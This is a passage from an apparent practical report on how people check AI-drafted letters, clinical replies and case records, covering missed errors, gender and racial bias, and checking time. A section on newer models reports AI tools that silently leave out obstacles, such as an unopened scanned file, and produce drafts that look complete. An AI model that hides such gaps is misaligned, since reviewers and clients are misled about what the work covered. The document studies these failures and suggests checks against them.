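Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft entirely unedited. At least 13 left each error in place, so at least four edited the draft but missed the error. An organisation that treats edited drafts as checked would have counted those four reviews as successes.

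Afterwards, 75% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were safe to use, 90% that they were trustworthy and 70% that they were accurate. These opinions had some basis, because 14 of the 18 drafts had no errors. But the physicians could judge only by the errors they had noticed, and on average they had dealt with between one and two of the four, so they would naturally report that the tool made few.

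The result is based on four errors. Nobody's health depended on the replies, so some physicians may have taken less care than they would at work. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty. A good tool would make errors much less often, and people tend to miss more errors when they are rare. Since every physician worked from drafts, the study cannot show how many mistakes they would have made writing the replies themselves. It does show that clinical expertise and the freedom to edit were not enough to make the check reliable.

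### What the drafts left out

At Dartmouth College, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) approached the same task by studying how much of a draft a clinician would keep. For *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, they collected 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians from the portal of a rural American health system. They trained models on 144,000 of these and took their test material from the other 2,000, and the main results come from a few hundred messages.

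For each test message, they compared the AI's draft with a reply that a clinician had written. A judging model, which agreed with expert human annotators 96% of the time, looked for each sentence of the clinician's reply in the draft. This gave two numbers. Recall (R) is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains, and precision (P) is the share of the draft that matches the reply. The study combines them in a single score:

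F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best commercial model in the test was Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a prompt that described what clinicians' replies usually do. It had 43% recall, 20% precision and a score of 0.26, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as a 26% reduction in the clinician's editing.

That reading assumes that deleting a sentence takes as much effort as writing one. At these rates, a clinician who wants to send ten sentences gets 4.3 of them from the draft and writes the other 5.7, but also has to read and delete about 17 unwanted sentences. The draft saves effort only if reading and deleting a sentence takes less than about a quarter of the effort of writing one. This is a rough calculation from averages, but it shows how a long draft can take a lot of work even when much of it is usable.

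A draft can score low without being full of errors. When Seegmiller and colleagues used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, that reply scored only 0.24, slightly worse than Gemini's. Good clinicians evidently write quite different replies to the same message. Clinicians working from a draft will also keep sentences they would never have written themselves, so they probably edit less than the score implies.

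Anchoring on a draft can reduce this variation between clinicians. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which six cancer doctors answered hypothetical patient messages. Their replies became longer and more alike when they worked from AI drafts. If people choose different content when they write independently but similar content when they edit the same draft, the draft partly determines what they include. This is welcome when the draft is complete, but if it leaves something out, every reply is likely to have the same gap.

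Seegmiller and colleagues also measured what kinds of content the drafts contained and compared clinicians with three small models that a hospital could run on its own computers.

| Content | Clinicians' replies | Drafts, minimal prompt | Drafts, prompt listing the types of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 85% | 94% | 95% |
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 26% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% | 13% |
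| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 94% |
| Treatment plan | 19% | 82% | 79% |
| What to do if things change | 22% | 18% | 18% |

The drafts gave explanations and recommendations where a clinician would often have asked a question. In an example from Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was worried about constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested that the medication might require some changes to her diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she might be pregnant.

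A reviewer looking for mistakes in that draft might not find any, because the advice about diet could be sound. The problem was that the draft answered too early. In benefits advice, similarly, a fluent letter can explain how to claim a means-tested benefit before anyone has asked whether the client has savings or lives with a partner. Comparing the letter with the notes would not help, since the notes lack this information too. The reviewer has to ask what they would want to know before giving this advice.

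The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. Two of the three sets of clinicians' replies came from paid experts whom the researchers had guided towards these types of content, and busy clinicians may ask fewer questions. The models are also much weaker than those of late 2026. In the last column, a few lines of instruction raised the share of drafts with questions about symptoms from 2% to 26%, which is encouraging, but did not reduce the unrequested assessments and treatment plans.

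### What clinicians do with drafts at work

Clinicians who use these tools with real patients ignore most of the drafts. Hu and colleagues report that staff at one American health system used 12% of 21,323 drafts, while average use at another was 20%. At a third, use rose from 17.5% to 35.8% in a later phase that added nurses, but staff sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low use in live pilots and a nearly universal need to edit drafts before sending them.

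This seems to conflict with the Biro simulation, in which physicians often sent even faulty drafts unchanged. One likely reason is that clinicians in the live pilots could skip any draft that did not suit them and write their own reply. Most of these pilots also used GPT-4, whose drafts clinicians often found too long, too focused on booking a visit or too nice. The simulation may better predict what happens once drafts are good enough that people want to use them.

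Reviewers who discard many drafts can still miss errors in the ones that look right. A clinician can see at a glance that a reply is too long or has the wrong tone, but has to open the patient's record to check whether the dose is right. In the study of cancer doctors, about 7% of the AI drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death, and the usage figures don't show whether clinicians discard those drafts more often than others. A charity whose advisers reject 80% of drafts should still check how many errors remain in the 20% they keep.

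### AI scribes in social work

A case record is harder to check than a letter in one respect, because the client may never see it. Mr Doyle might ring to ask about his deadline, but a family is unlikely to correct a note they do not know exists. The worker who was at the visit is best placed to find a mistake.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's 39 interviews about AI scribes, published in February 2026, are the main British research on how social workers check drafted letters and case records. The interviews took place in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr, and included managers. Most of the social workers were very enthusiastic about the scribes. Imogen Parker, an associate director at the institute, explained why in Global Government Forum, saying that social workers spend only about 20% of their week face to face with the people they support and that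 the scribes gave some of them more time for it. One scribe was already in use at 85 local authorities in 2025.

Councils gave workers a lot of freedom in how they used the tools. Some workers wanted only the transcript, others relied on the summary, and some dictated notes while travelling between appointments. These uses need different checks. A dictated note has one speaker, who knows what they meant to say. When workers check a summary of a family meeting, they also have to confirm who said what, because an angry uncle's remark means something different if the record attributes it to the mother.

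Some social workers spent hours on checking, and Parker wrote that it was unclear how much checking the outputs need or how well the current approach works. Councils are also slow to find out. *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*, published by Local Government Lawyer, reports that the institute described councils' approaches to ethics and evaluation as "limited and light-touch". The evaluations focused on efficiency, and by that measure skimming looks better than careful checking.

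The interviews show that scribes make serious errors and that some workers catch them. The false report of suicidal ideation is the clearest case. But interviews cannot show how many errors workers miss, because people can describe only the mistakes they noticed. A social worker who remembers correcting three false statements may have caught every error the tool made, or only three of 30.

Interviews can even make good review look bad. Someone who spends an hour checking every note will have more errors to report than someone who skims, who may honestly say that the tool is accurate. A council that compared two teams by reported errors could conclude that the careful team had the worse tool.

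People are also more likely to remember shocking inventions than omissions. A worker who was in the room will probably notice an invented mention of suicide. But if the client spoke about suicide once, indirectly, and the summary left it out, the note would read as a calm account of an ordinary visit. A worker who missed the omission couldn't tell an interviewer about it. Parker makes a similar point about gender bias in summaries, which may be harder to spot than a plain inaccuracy.

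To learn how many errors get through, a council would have to re-check a sample of approved notes against the recordings, where it still has them and is allowed to use them for this. The sample should include some notes that social workers wrote themselves, for comparison, because Parker acknowledges that these tools, used responsibly, may produce notes at least as good as an overworked social worker's own.

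### Documents the tool could not open

Newer models create a further problem for reviewers. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests these models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes OpenAI's findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and says the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other tests of this general kind.

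Suppose Mr Doyle's adviser gives a tool the call notes, the DWP's decision letter and a scanned report from the physiotherapist, and asks it to draft the request for a reconsideration. The tool cannot open the scan, so it drafts the request from the other two documents and does not mention the problem. The request leaves out the physiotherapist's measurements of how far Mr Doyle can walk, which might have won the case. The adviser compares the request with the notes and finds that everything matches. Checking it against a list of required points drawn up from the notes would not reveal the omission either.

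The adviser needs to check what went into the draft before checking the prose. The safest evidence is the software's log of which files it opened, because the tool's summary of its work may be wrong. If there is no log, the adviser can ask the tool for a short quotation from each document and then find it in the original, since a model can invent quotations. When an AI scribe wrote the draft, comparing the length of the recording with the length of the visit can show whether part of the visit is missing. A recording that stopped after 40 minutes of a 60-minute visit can still produce a tidy summary, and people often save the most difficult subject for the end.

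OpenAI's tests did not involve advice letters, so their results do not give an error rate for casework. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. A charity could tell its tool to begin every draft with a list of anything it could not open or find. That would probably help, but a draft without such a list would still not prove that the tool had read everything.

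### When checking cancels the saving

An adviser who writes a letter without AI has to read the notes first. With an AI draft, the adviser can skip that reading, which accounts for much of the apparent time saving. Checking the draft properly requires reading the notes, so most of the time the tool can safely save is time spent composing.

Let c be the time spent on prompting the tool, reading the draft and checking it, as a share of the time the letter would take by hand. Let e be the time spent on edits, measured the same way. Then

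Share of time saved = 1 − c − e

Suppose Mr Doyle's letter would take 20 minutes by hand. With the tool, the adviser spends one minute on the prompt, five on reading the notes and listing the points, two on reading the draft, four on comparing the two and three on edits. So c is 12/20, or 60%, and e is 3/20, or 15%. The tool saves five minutes, or 25%. An adviser who skipped the notes and the comparison would finish in six minutes at most and save 70% or more, but finding the missing deadline takes the other nine minutes. These timings are invented, and a charity would need to time its own staff.

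Checking a drafted case record against the full transcript can take longer than writing the record by hand. At 150 words a minute, a one-hour visit produces a transcript of about 9,000 words, which takes 37.5 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. If reading the summary and correcting it take five minutes each, the total is 47.5 minutes. A social worker who could have written the record by hand in 45 minutes would lose two and a half minutes by using the tool.

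She could instead check the summary from memory on the same day, and open the transcript only for statements about risk, dates, money and anything she does not recall. If that took ten minutes, the whole task would take 20 minutes and she would save 25. She would probably catch an invented statement, but she could miss something the client said that she had forgotten and the summary had left out. Such differences in method may explain much of the range in checking times that the Ada Lovelace Institute found, because checking the same note could easily take a few minutes or more than an hour.

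Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of the Dartmouth study, told Dartmouth that physicians he works with save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guessed that they would need to edit less than 30% of a draft to benefit substantially, and said that editing 75% might take longer than starting again. If edits take time in proportion to the text they replace, a break-even point of 75% implies that prompting, reading and checking take about 25% of the writing time. This is plausible for a short reply when everything relevant fits on one screen. In Mr Doyle's case, those steps take 60% of the writing time, so edits worth the other 40% would cancel the saving. Longer sources take longer to check, so drafts based on them must need fewer edits to save time.

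Burdick's figures are impressions, and the Dartmouth researchers have not yet timed clinicians as they edit. The live pilots that did measure time found little or no saving. In one that Hu and colleagues describe, clinicians spent as long reading and writing as before, although their workload and exhaustion scores fell significantly. In another, of 10,679 replies, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer messages. They kept the drafts' pleasantries but made substantive edits to the rest. Less exhausting work is a benefit and may be reason enough to keep a tool, but it doesn't free time for other clients.

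Managers may still plan as if it did. One team leader in the Ada Lovelace research suggested that larger caseloads or quicker appointments could eventually absorb the time scribes save. Parker argues that councils should protect some of that time for review. At the timings in Mr Doyle's case, a charity that sends 400 letters a month would save about 33 hours with the full check and at least 93 hours without it. If the charity cuts its staffing by 93 hours, the remaining advisers can get through the letters only by skipping the check.

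## Biased wording and recommendations that reviewers do not notice

Reading the notes before the draft helps a reviewer find a missing deadline, because the notes contain it. It is much less help when a tool describes one group of people's needs more weakly than another's. Suppose a housing charity visits two tenants, Mr Reid and Mrs Palmer, whose circumstances happen to be the same. Both sets of notes read: "81, lives alone, first-floor flat. Arthritis, heart failure. Two falls since May. Can't do stairs without help. Daughter visits Sundays." An AI tool drafts a summary for each file:

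> Mr Reid, 81, lives alone and has a complex medical history, including arthritis and heart failure. He has fallen twice since May and is unable to use the stairs without help.

> Mrs Palmer, 81, lives in a first-floor flat and has arthritis and heart failure. Despite some recent falls, she manages the stairs with help, and her daughter visits every Sunday.

Both summaries agree with the notes. "Unable to use the stairs without help" and "manages the stairs with help" mean the same thing, but a manager with one occupational therapy appointment left would probably give it to Mr Reid.

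As with the sentence about Ms Keogh keeping on top of her money, a caseworker who sees only one of these summaries has no reason to object. Even if Mrs Palmer's caseworker wondered whether hers was too mild, they could not tell from the notes, because someone's trouble with stairs can be fairly described in many ways, whereas a deadline is either right or wrong. The fault is that the tool used a strong description for the man and a mild one for the woman, which matters most if it does so regularly. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises a similar difficulty about hiring. People overseeing an AI system have to guard against unfair results as well as inaccurate ones, but they often have no agreed unbiased result to compare its output with.

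### The LSE study of care records

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested four language models on pairs of care records that differed only in the person's gender. The records came from a London council and dated from 2010 to 2020. Each contained a social worker's short description of an older person's needs.

Rickman kept portraits of 200 to 500 words and removed any whose situation would not be comparable if the gender changed, such as those that mentioned a mastectomy or domestic violence. Llama 3, a language model from Meta, corrected the spelling and then rewrote each text for the other gender, changing "Mrs Smith" to "Mr Smith" and "her one-bedroom flat" to "his one-bedroom flat". Rickman then discarded every pair whose sentences differed in number or length, ignoring gendered words. This left 617 pairs, 361 originally about women and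 256 about men.

Four models summarised these texts: BART (Meta, 2019), T5 (Google, 2019), Llama 3 (2024) and Gemma (Google, 2024). Each summarised both versions of every text at six maximum lengths, which produced 29,616 summaries.

The test applies a standard called counterfactual fairness. In simplified form, it requires that

P(summary | notes, woman) = P(summary | notes, man)

By this definition, the model should be equally likely to write a given summary whichever gender the notes state, apart from words like "he" and "she". The definition compares probabilities because a model picks its words partly by chance, so one pair of differing summaries is weak evidence of bias. Rickman therefore counted words across thousands of summaries. The paired notes used every relevant word equally often for men and women, so a consistent difference in the summaries had to come from the model.

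Llama 3 showed no significant difference in themes or individual words. BART and T5 showed some, and Gemma showed the most.

| In Gemma's summaries | About women | About men |
|---|---|---|
| Terms for physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Terms for mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

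The last row reflects Gemma's tendency to begin a woman's summary with "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs" where a man's began "Mr Smith has care needs". "Despite" tended to introduce a remark about how well a woman was coping. In one pair, the man's summary said he lived alone and had a "complex medical history", no care package and poor mobility. The woman's said, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." In another pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid, while the woman's referred to "subsequent health complications".

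Rickman also checked whether the models had invented diagnoses for one gender or left them out for the other. A search for 54 medical terms found that the models had invented one only 18 times in almost 1.6 million opportunities, so Gemma's differences between genders came mainly from leaving out or softening women's conditions. A reviewer who looks only for false statements would find almost nothing to correct.

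The differences are also too small to notice in ordinary work. In Gemma's 3,702 summaries for each gender, "complex" appeared about 4.5 times per 100 for men and 2.8 times per 100 for women, so a caseworker who read 100 of each would see it about two more times for men. Terms for physical health were only 5% more common for men, and terms for mental health 8% more common. The apparently large difference in the use of "disabled" is based on 19 uses.

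### What the study leaves open

No social worker read these summaries in the study, and Rickman did not measure any decision about care. Milder wording could plausibly lead to less care, because managers use such records to judge urgency. An in-person assessment should correct some of the first impression, although Rickman thinks it is optimistic to expect a full correction. An experiment could test whether milder wording reduces care by giving social workers one summary from each pair and asking them how many hours of care the person needs.

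The test also does not show that the tools councils use today have the same fault. LSE says that more than half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers, but it is unclear which models. The versions of Gemma and Llama 3 in the test were small even by 2024 standards. Llama 3's result suggests that the bias is avoidable, but it does not show that the model is unbiased in other work. Rickman cites another study that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised material from Wikipedia.

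Stronger wording can help or harm the person it describes. The word "unable" may bring a man more support in a care assessment, but it could count against him in an assessment of whether he can look after his grandchildren. A charity therefore has to judge a difference in wording by what the document is for.

### Biased advice that people miss

Recommendations are easier to study than wording because researchers can count how often people follow them. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) showed 260 people recommendations, some of them biased, about job applicants. About 60% of participants did not notice the bias.

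In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues measured how far such bias carries over into people's own choices. They asked 528 people in the United States to pick three of five applicants for an interview, in up to four rounds each. Two applicants were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and was included to disguise the study's purpose and identify participants who were not paying attention. Participants who avoided the unqualified applicant had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

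The first round had no AI. In the other rounds, participants saw AI recommendations that the researchers had set to be neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. For moderate bias, the researchers used rates from tests of real language models, or reversed those rates to favour the other group. The table gives the researchers' estimates for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner.

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white applicants | How often participants did |
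|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards white applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased towards the other group | 0% | 9% |

Participants had no overall preference without the AI. When the AI was moderately biased, their choices matched its bias almost exactly, in either direction. Kyra Wilson told the University of Washington (2025) that people accepted the AI's biases "unless bias is obvious", but the table shows that people still followed the severe bias about nine times in ten.

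The four qualified applicants were equally good, so a reviewer looking at any one of these decisions could not have called it wrong. The unfairness is visible only when the decisions are counted together, as with Mr Reid and Mrs Palmer. The equal qualifications probably also exaggerate the effect, because a suggestion has most influence when there is little else to choose by. Most of the participants were not professional recruiters, and they had four minutes per round.

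Some participants said afterwards that the AI's recommendations had not been important to them. Their choices moved by only about four percentage points on average when a severe bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49 points when it went against those stereotypes. They seem to have resisted bias they knew to look for and missed the unfamiliar kind. This is a concern for casework, where few people would think to check how often a tool uses the word "despite".

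Taking a test of unconscious associations before the task appeared to make people's choices about 13% less stereotyped. This result is tentative because no individual comparison was statistically significant and people's test scores did not predict their choices.

### Bias that the reviewer shares

A reviewer may also let a biased recommendation through because it fits what they already believe. The public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc use the term selective adherence for people's tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. In their experiments, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. But in a second experiment, participants were more inclined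 to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and this was equally true of algorithmic and human advice.

A third experiment, with Dutch civil servants, did not find selective adherence. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities had wrongly accused many families of childcare benefit fraud, with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, greater alertness can weaken selective adherence, but the experiment does not show how a charity could bring this about.

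*'Just like I thought'* tested how Dutch police officers responded to a mock system for predicting crime. The officers followed its recommendations when these agreed with their own professional judgement, and explanations did not affect their trust. Such officers may well overrule a faulty recommendation that seems wrong to them, but they may equally overrule a fair one that conflicts with their prejudices.

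The largest of these experiments with professionals comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they could repay a lender or keep the money. They then trained AI models to predict how well each person had done. A "generic" version used gender and nationality among its inputs, and a "fair" version left them out.

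Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals acted as employers or lenders and chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. They earned more if an applicant they chose had done well. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair version and a third had the generic version, which strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers told people with the generic version that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

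Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI and turned into a preference for men with the generic one. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. People followed the two versions equally often, despite what the researchers had told them.

Reviewers did not follow either version of the AI closely. Even when it graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Yet this weak influence was enough to reverse the overall direction of gender bias. Managers therefore cannot assume that staff who often overrule a tool are too independent to pass on its bias.

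Professionals who said beforehand that they preferred one nationality were more likely to choose it, and this effect was about as strong with either AI as with none. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people followed the generic AI more often when it agreed with them, but this need not mean they trusted it selectively. If the AI pushes everyone slightly towards men, people who already lean that way will agree with it more often even if its advice influences everyone equally.

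In interviews with 13 of the participants, people said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions were right.

A charity needs to know how a reviewer decides without a tool to tell whether the reviewer shares the tool's bias or only misses it. In the Washington experiment, people made balanced choices without the tool, so most of the bias they adopted from it was new to them. Seeing a biased tool's results side by side might be enough for such reviewers to correct it. A reviewer who already prefers one group may see nothing wrong with the same results, so someone else needs to check both the reviewer's decisions and the tool's.

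### When people made the results fairer

Reviewers do not always pass on a tool's bias. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) used a real recruitment platform to compare recruiters who searched a CV database themselves, an AI that matched candidates to jobs, and a combination of the two. The human recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than the AI's, and more deliberation led to fairer results. The child welfare hotline workers in Allegheny County likewise kept racial gaps narrower than their tool alone would have.

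The difference may be whether people form their own view before they see the AI's, which also seems to matter for factual errors. Recruiters who search for themselves form a view first, while participants in the Washington experiment saw the AI's picks alongside the CVs and had little time to read.

In *Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management*, a German hiring experiment, participants without AI selected a high number of candidates of a foreign race. Those who received AI recommendations selected fewer, and were less likely to pick such a candidate when the AI had recommended them. The researchers suggest that people were reacting against the algorithm. A charity that buys a fairer tool to correct its staff's bias could therefore get the opposite result, and would not know unless it checked the final decisions.

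### Keeping the bias after the tool has gone

A biased tool may continue to influence people after it is withdrawn. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reports three experiments in which people performed a simulated medical diagnosis task, some of them with a biased AI. The AI's errors affected the decisions of the people it assisted, and they made the same errors when they later did the task alone.

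In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had participants classify images of fictitious tissue samples by whether dark or light cells predominated, 60 with an AI's help and then 25 without. They report that people had clear criteria for the task, could do it well unaided, and could have noticed the AI's mistakes. The AI erred in a consistent direction, so the researchers could see whether participants made the same kind of mistake in the last 25. Warnings about AI error reduced this carry-over.

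*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who repeatedly interact with biased AI systems become more biased themselves, across a range of tasks. Vicente and Matute also describe a case study by Kwong and colleagues, in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions.

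These results may not transfer fully to casework. Experienced social workers have firmer habits than participants who learned a rule about coloured cells a few minutes earlier, and none of these experiments tested the wording of case notes. But a worker who has read several hundred summaries that say women "manage well despite" their conditions could plausibly start to write that way. If a council discovers a bias and switches the tool off, it should also check the notes that staff write unaided afterwards. Unaided notes written after the tool was introduced may already contain some of its bias, so notes from before then are a better baseline for judging AI-assisted work.

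### Swapping one detail

A charity can run a simple version of Rickman's test on its own tool. Someone removes the client's identity from a set of notes, makes a copy, and changes only the client's gender in the copy. They run both versions through the tool and replace names and pronouns in the summaries with "the client". A colleague who does not know which version is which then picks the summary whose client seems to need more help.

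With an unbiased tool, the choices should split roughly evenly. In 20 pairs, a split of 15 to 5 or wider would happen by chance only about 4% of the time, so it would be good evidence of bias. But 20 pairs will reliably detect only a strong bias. If the man's summary sounds more serious in 65% of cases, 20 pairs have about a one in four chance of producing a split that wide in that direction. About 85 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting this bias, and reading them at two minutes a pair would take just under three hours.

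The tester should first run some unchanged notes through the tool twice to see how much the summaries vary by chance. Letting another AI compare the summaries is risky. Rickman had to drop one tone-scoring program because it gave different scores to texts that were identical except for gender.

Testing for racial bias takes more care. Changing the name may not be enough, because names are an uncertain signal of someone's background. Wilson and colleagues made the signal clearer by adding membership of groups such as an Asian student union. The changed detail must also be one that should not affect the answer. Nationality and immigration status can legally affect which benefits a person may claim, so a chatbot that gives two nationalities different answers may be right. Pregnancy and domestic abuse can similarly justify different answers in tests for gender bias, and an experienced adviser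 has to read those answers individually.

This procedure tests the tool without human review. The charity can find out whether review removes a difference by having staff edit the summaries as usual before the comparison, with nobody editing both versions of the same case.

### Comparing groups

Gaudeul and colleagues recommend regular checks for bias in AI-assisted decisions, and the experts they consulted stressed real outcomes over compliance with rules. Suppose a tool marks 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women as urgent, and reviewers then raise another eight men and two women to urgent. The gap grows from 10 percentage points to 16. The men may have had more urgent needs, so the figures do not prove that the tool or the reviewers were biased. But the charity can use them to decide which files to read next, starting with the ten cases that reviewers changed.

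With 100 people in each group, a gap of 10 points in such a comparison could easily be chance. A charity would need about 2,000 ordinary summaries of men and 2,000 of women to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in wording as small as Gemma's in the use of "complex". Even then, the men's and women's different needs could explain the difference. Swapped pairs avoid that problem because the needs are identical by design.

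### Accents and languages

An AI scribe can treat people unequally even at the transcription stage, because speech recognition tends to be less accurate for accents that were rare in its training recordings. A council can test this by asking several people with different accents to read the same script of a fictional visit, using the microphone and room that staff normally use. Readers should use their own accents, because an imitation would not show how well the tool recognises the real accent.

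The usual measure is the word error rate:

Word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the software replaced with a wrong one, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the script. If the software makes 15 errors in 500 words for one reader and 60 for another, the rates are 3% and 12%.

The error rate should not be the only measure, because it counts every word equally. Transcribing "I can't manage the stairs" as "I can manage the stairs" adds only 0.2 percentage points in a 500-word script. The tester should therefore list ten facts that matter, such as medication, falls and any mention of self-harm, and count how many appear correctly in each transcript. It is more important to do the same count on the summaries, because a summary may leave out what the software could not recognize, whereas a garbled transcript at least looks wrong.

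The script should also include the ways clients speak, such as switching between languages, slurring their speech after a stroke, or talking through an interpreter. With an interpreter, the tester should check whether the tool confuses the interpreter's words with the client's or drops what the client said in another language. Someone who speaks that language has to check the result, because other reviewers cannot tell what is missing.

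### What a small charity can do

A charity that writes 20 summaries a month would need almost 17 years to collect 4,000, so it should not plan to find biased wording by comparing its own clients. It can first ask the supplier which model the tool uses, whether anyone has run swapped tests on it, and what the results were for notes like the charity's. A general statement that the tool is fair is of little use, because two models of the same generation differed so much in Rickman's study.

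It can also run 20 swapped pairs when it adopts the tool and again after a major update. This doesn't require real client records, because Rickman published the study's code with about 400 synthetic case notes, which gave results consistent with those from the real notes. Several charities that use the same tool could each read 20 different pairs and pool the results, which would bring them close to the 85 pairs needed to detect a moderate bias.

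Between tests, a manager could compare ten approved summaries every few months to see how each one describes what the person cannot do. Ten are far too few for statistics, but they allow comparisons that a caseworker checking one summary cannot make. If the charity cannot manage even that, it should be cautious about letting the tool rank clients or recommend who gets help first. The tool can instead list what the notes say about falls, stairs and who visits, and leave the caseworker to judge how urgent the need is.

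## What training and task design change

A manager whose advisers miss half of the seeded errors in their queue can try to change what advisers know or how they check. A warning or a short course is cheaper, but an adviser who knows that a tool makes mistakes can still miss one in a letter. The physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had 20 hours of training in AI, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, cite older medical studies in which prompts at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias did.

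### Warnings about AI error

In three experiments, Vicente and Matute tested the simplest form of training, a message on the screen. An AI helped participants classify 60 tissue samples. It was right about 50 and wrong about the other ten, which all had the same mix of dark and light cells.

In the first experiment, one group of students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy (175 students in total). The other two experiments recruited 198 and 243 people online and warned some of them that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased. The third experiment also had a group that never used the AI. The table shows how often people misclassified the mix that the AI got wrong, first with its recommendations and then after the researchers had switched the AI off.

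| Experiment | Warned about errors | No warning | Never had the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (20% wrong) | 13%, then 7% | 29%, then 19% | – |
| 2 (general warning) | 17%, then 14% | 30%, then 28% | – |
| 3 (general warning) | 32%, then 15% | 35%, then 24% | 4%, then 6% |

The first two experiments suggest a modest benefit. The message people read accounted for about 4% of the variation in their error rates (partial eta squared of about 0.04). In the first experiment, the warning did not make people reject good advice, since the groups did equally well on the other samples.

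The third experiment repeated the second with the same warning, but this time the warning barely helped while the AI was on. Pooled across both experiments, error rates were about 24% with the warning and 32% without it. Even warned participants did far worse than people who had no AI.

Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still helped in the third experiment after the AI was turned off. Warned participants no longer did significantly worse than those who had never used the AI, while unwarned participants did. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly, so this is weak evidence. The advice to state a tool's error rate instead of its accuracy is also tentative. Students who read that 80% of recommendations were correct made errors on 20% of the critical samples, compared with 13% for those who read about errors, but the difference was not significant.

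Participants could know that the AI made errors and still follow its wrong recommendations. In the first experiment, students who read nothing about its accuracy estimated that 22% of its recommendations were wrong. Their estimate was the closest of the three groups' to the true figure of 17%, yet they followed the wrong recommendations most often. In the third experiment, more than 80% of those with the AI said they had noticed it making errors. An adviser may similarly know that one letter in 20 is faulty without being able to tell whether the letter they are checking is one of them.

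The task was easy and took about 15 minutes, so the experiments cannot show whether a warning still works after someone has worked on letters for a month. Government Communications compares disclaimers on AI tools to "may contain nuts" labels and considers them unlikely to work alone, partly because few people read them. A charity may as well include a warning, but it probably won't help much.

### A signal attached to each case

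*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, June 2026) reports a follow-up to the physicians' trial in which the researchers tried to improve the result. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six fictitious patients, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. As before, three of the six recommendations contained planted errors.

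Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw a "nudge" that showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light for the recommendation in front of them. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the colour depended on the average of three language models' confidence ratings for the recommendation. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but under 100%, and green at 100%.

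Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Flawed advice lowered physicians' scores by 14 points in the earlier trial, so the nudge may recover around half of that loss, although the two trials used different models and participants. The 7.6 points is an average over all six cases. If the whole gain came from the three cases with flawed advice, it averaged about 15 points there, but some of it could have come from physicians trusting good advice more.

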